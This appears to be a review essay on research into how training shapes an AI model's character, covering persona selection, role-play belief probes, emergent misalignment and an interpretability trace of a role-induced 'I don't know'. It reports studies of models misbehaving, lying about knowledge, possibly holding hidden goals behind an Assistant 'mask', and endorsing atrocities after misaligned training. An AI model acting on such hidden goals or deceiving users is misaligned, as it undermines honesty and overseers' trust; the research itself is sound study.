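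The results of training on advice are the best evidence that character carries over. In this training, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, yet the AI then behaved well when it faced dilemmas itself. This took about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of dilemmas similar to those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test results but had not reduced misconduct on measures unlike the test.

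*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) varied what a model learned about its intended character before it saw any example responses. Two models that first trained on different documents about that character ended up with different values after training on identical examples. We would expect this if models treat examples as evidence about a character, since people who start with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

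Other results suggest that the lessons are tied to one character, or perhaps just to its name. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

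Nine months after helping to write the post on persona selection, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which include both narrow and broad effects. We therefore can't assume that a lesson will generalize just because it concerns the Assistant's character. The persona account needs a rule for when a response teaches a model about its character and when it teaches the model only about the situation. Kutasov and colleagues think that giving reasons makes the difference, though they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

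### Whether anything else has goals

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's character explains all of a model's behavior. At one extreme of the views they consider, the underlying model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user would see the same denial either way, but the second character would not be lying.

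One of their experiments shows how hard it is to choose between these views. They wrote a user message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, then had the model continue the message. In one version, heads meant a probability problem that Claude likes and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, it favored the outcome Claude would prefer, while its base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

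The model was writing the user's words, so we can't explain the result by saying that the Assistant was speaking. The result counts against the strictest view, that a trained model only predicts text. But someone who holds the mask view can say that the model itself has preferences, and someone who holds the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues concede that such observations do little to settle which view is right.

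The role-play account is similarly flexible about mistakes that few people would make, such as writing that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Its proponents compare these to errors by a novelist who doesn't know the right answer and so can't give it to a character. This is reasonable for arithmetic. But if humanlike behavior supports the account and any other behavior is treated as poor acting, little could count against it. The proponents do accept that text written for some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, would be evidence against the account.

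They also expect that much more post-training could weaken the role-play account. Programs that learn chess only by playing can pursue a goal without imitating human characters, so a language model might also learn goals that don't belong to a persona.

### Whether a model represents its role's claims as true

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that figure's beliefs as true. For each of 15 personas, they collected false claims the person would have accepted and others the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light travels through an invisible aether but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. They trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and scaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a claim and then challenged it with "Are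 you sure? Many experts disagree."

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The second row is for a more thorough method that also trains the model on descriptions of itself written in character.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

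The last row isn't strictly comparable because it uses different claims from the other rows. Its shift covers only statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, and its other two figures cover a wider set.

After training on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the historical figure 98 percent of the time, but its internal representation of the figure's false beliefs hardly changed. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether exists, but when challenged, it replies that it is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The real Darwin might have said the same, so backing down could be part of the performance. But when a claim was both true and accepted at the time, these models defended it in 65 percent of cases, so modesty can't be the whole explanation.

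This is role-play in something like the actor's sense. The result of the thorough training fell in between, since the model defended most of its claims but its internal representation moved only a little. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that "believing what you say" has several parts. A model can assert a claim, defend it, reason from it and represent it as true, and a training method can affect some of these much more than others. Asking whether a model is role-playing or sincere reduces four measurements to a single yes or no. The measurement of whether the model represents a claim as true is the least certain, because the probe may partly respond to how plausible the claim sounds.

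They also explain emergent misalignment differently from Marks and colleagues, suggesting that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. As evidence, they note that the misaligned Llama model's internal direction for truth had a similarity of only 0.58 with the original. But the thorough character training reduced the similarity even more, to an average of 0.40, so a large change doesn't rule out a character. A malicious character who sincerely believed the claims might also produce the larger shift toward "true".

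### A preschool child and the square root of 27

The most detailed account of how a role changes an answer, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), is based on a single prompt. Isaac Kauvar told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When given no role or told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

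Kauvar traced the reply through the model's internal features. The words "preschool student" activate a feature for young children, although the prompt doesn't mention age, and this leads to features for role-playing as a child. These strengthen a feature for "I don't know". A feature for hard problems has the same effect, but it isn't enough by itself, since it is also active for the graduate student.

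Kauvar could alter these steps. Without assigning the model a role, he strengthened the first child feature and asked the model its age. It said it was five years old. Normally it says it is an AI made by Anthropic. Anthropic asks readers to treat such results as preliminary, and other roles may work differently.

The circuit also helps predict when the child will answer. When the model is asked for the square root of 25, the feature for hard problems is inactive, and the model gives the answer while still playing the child. When Kauvar strengthened that feature, the child became more likely to refuse. The word "role-play" alone would have led us to expect a preschooler to know neither root.
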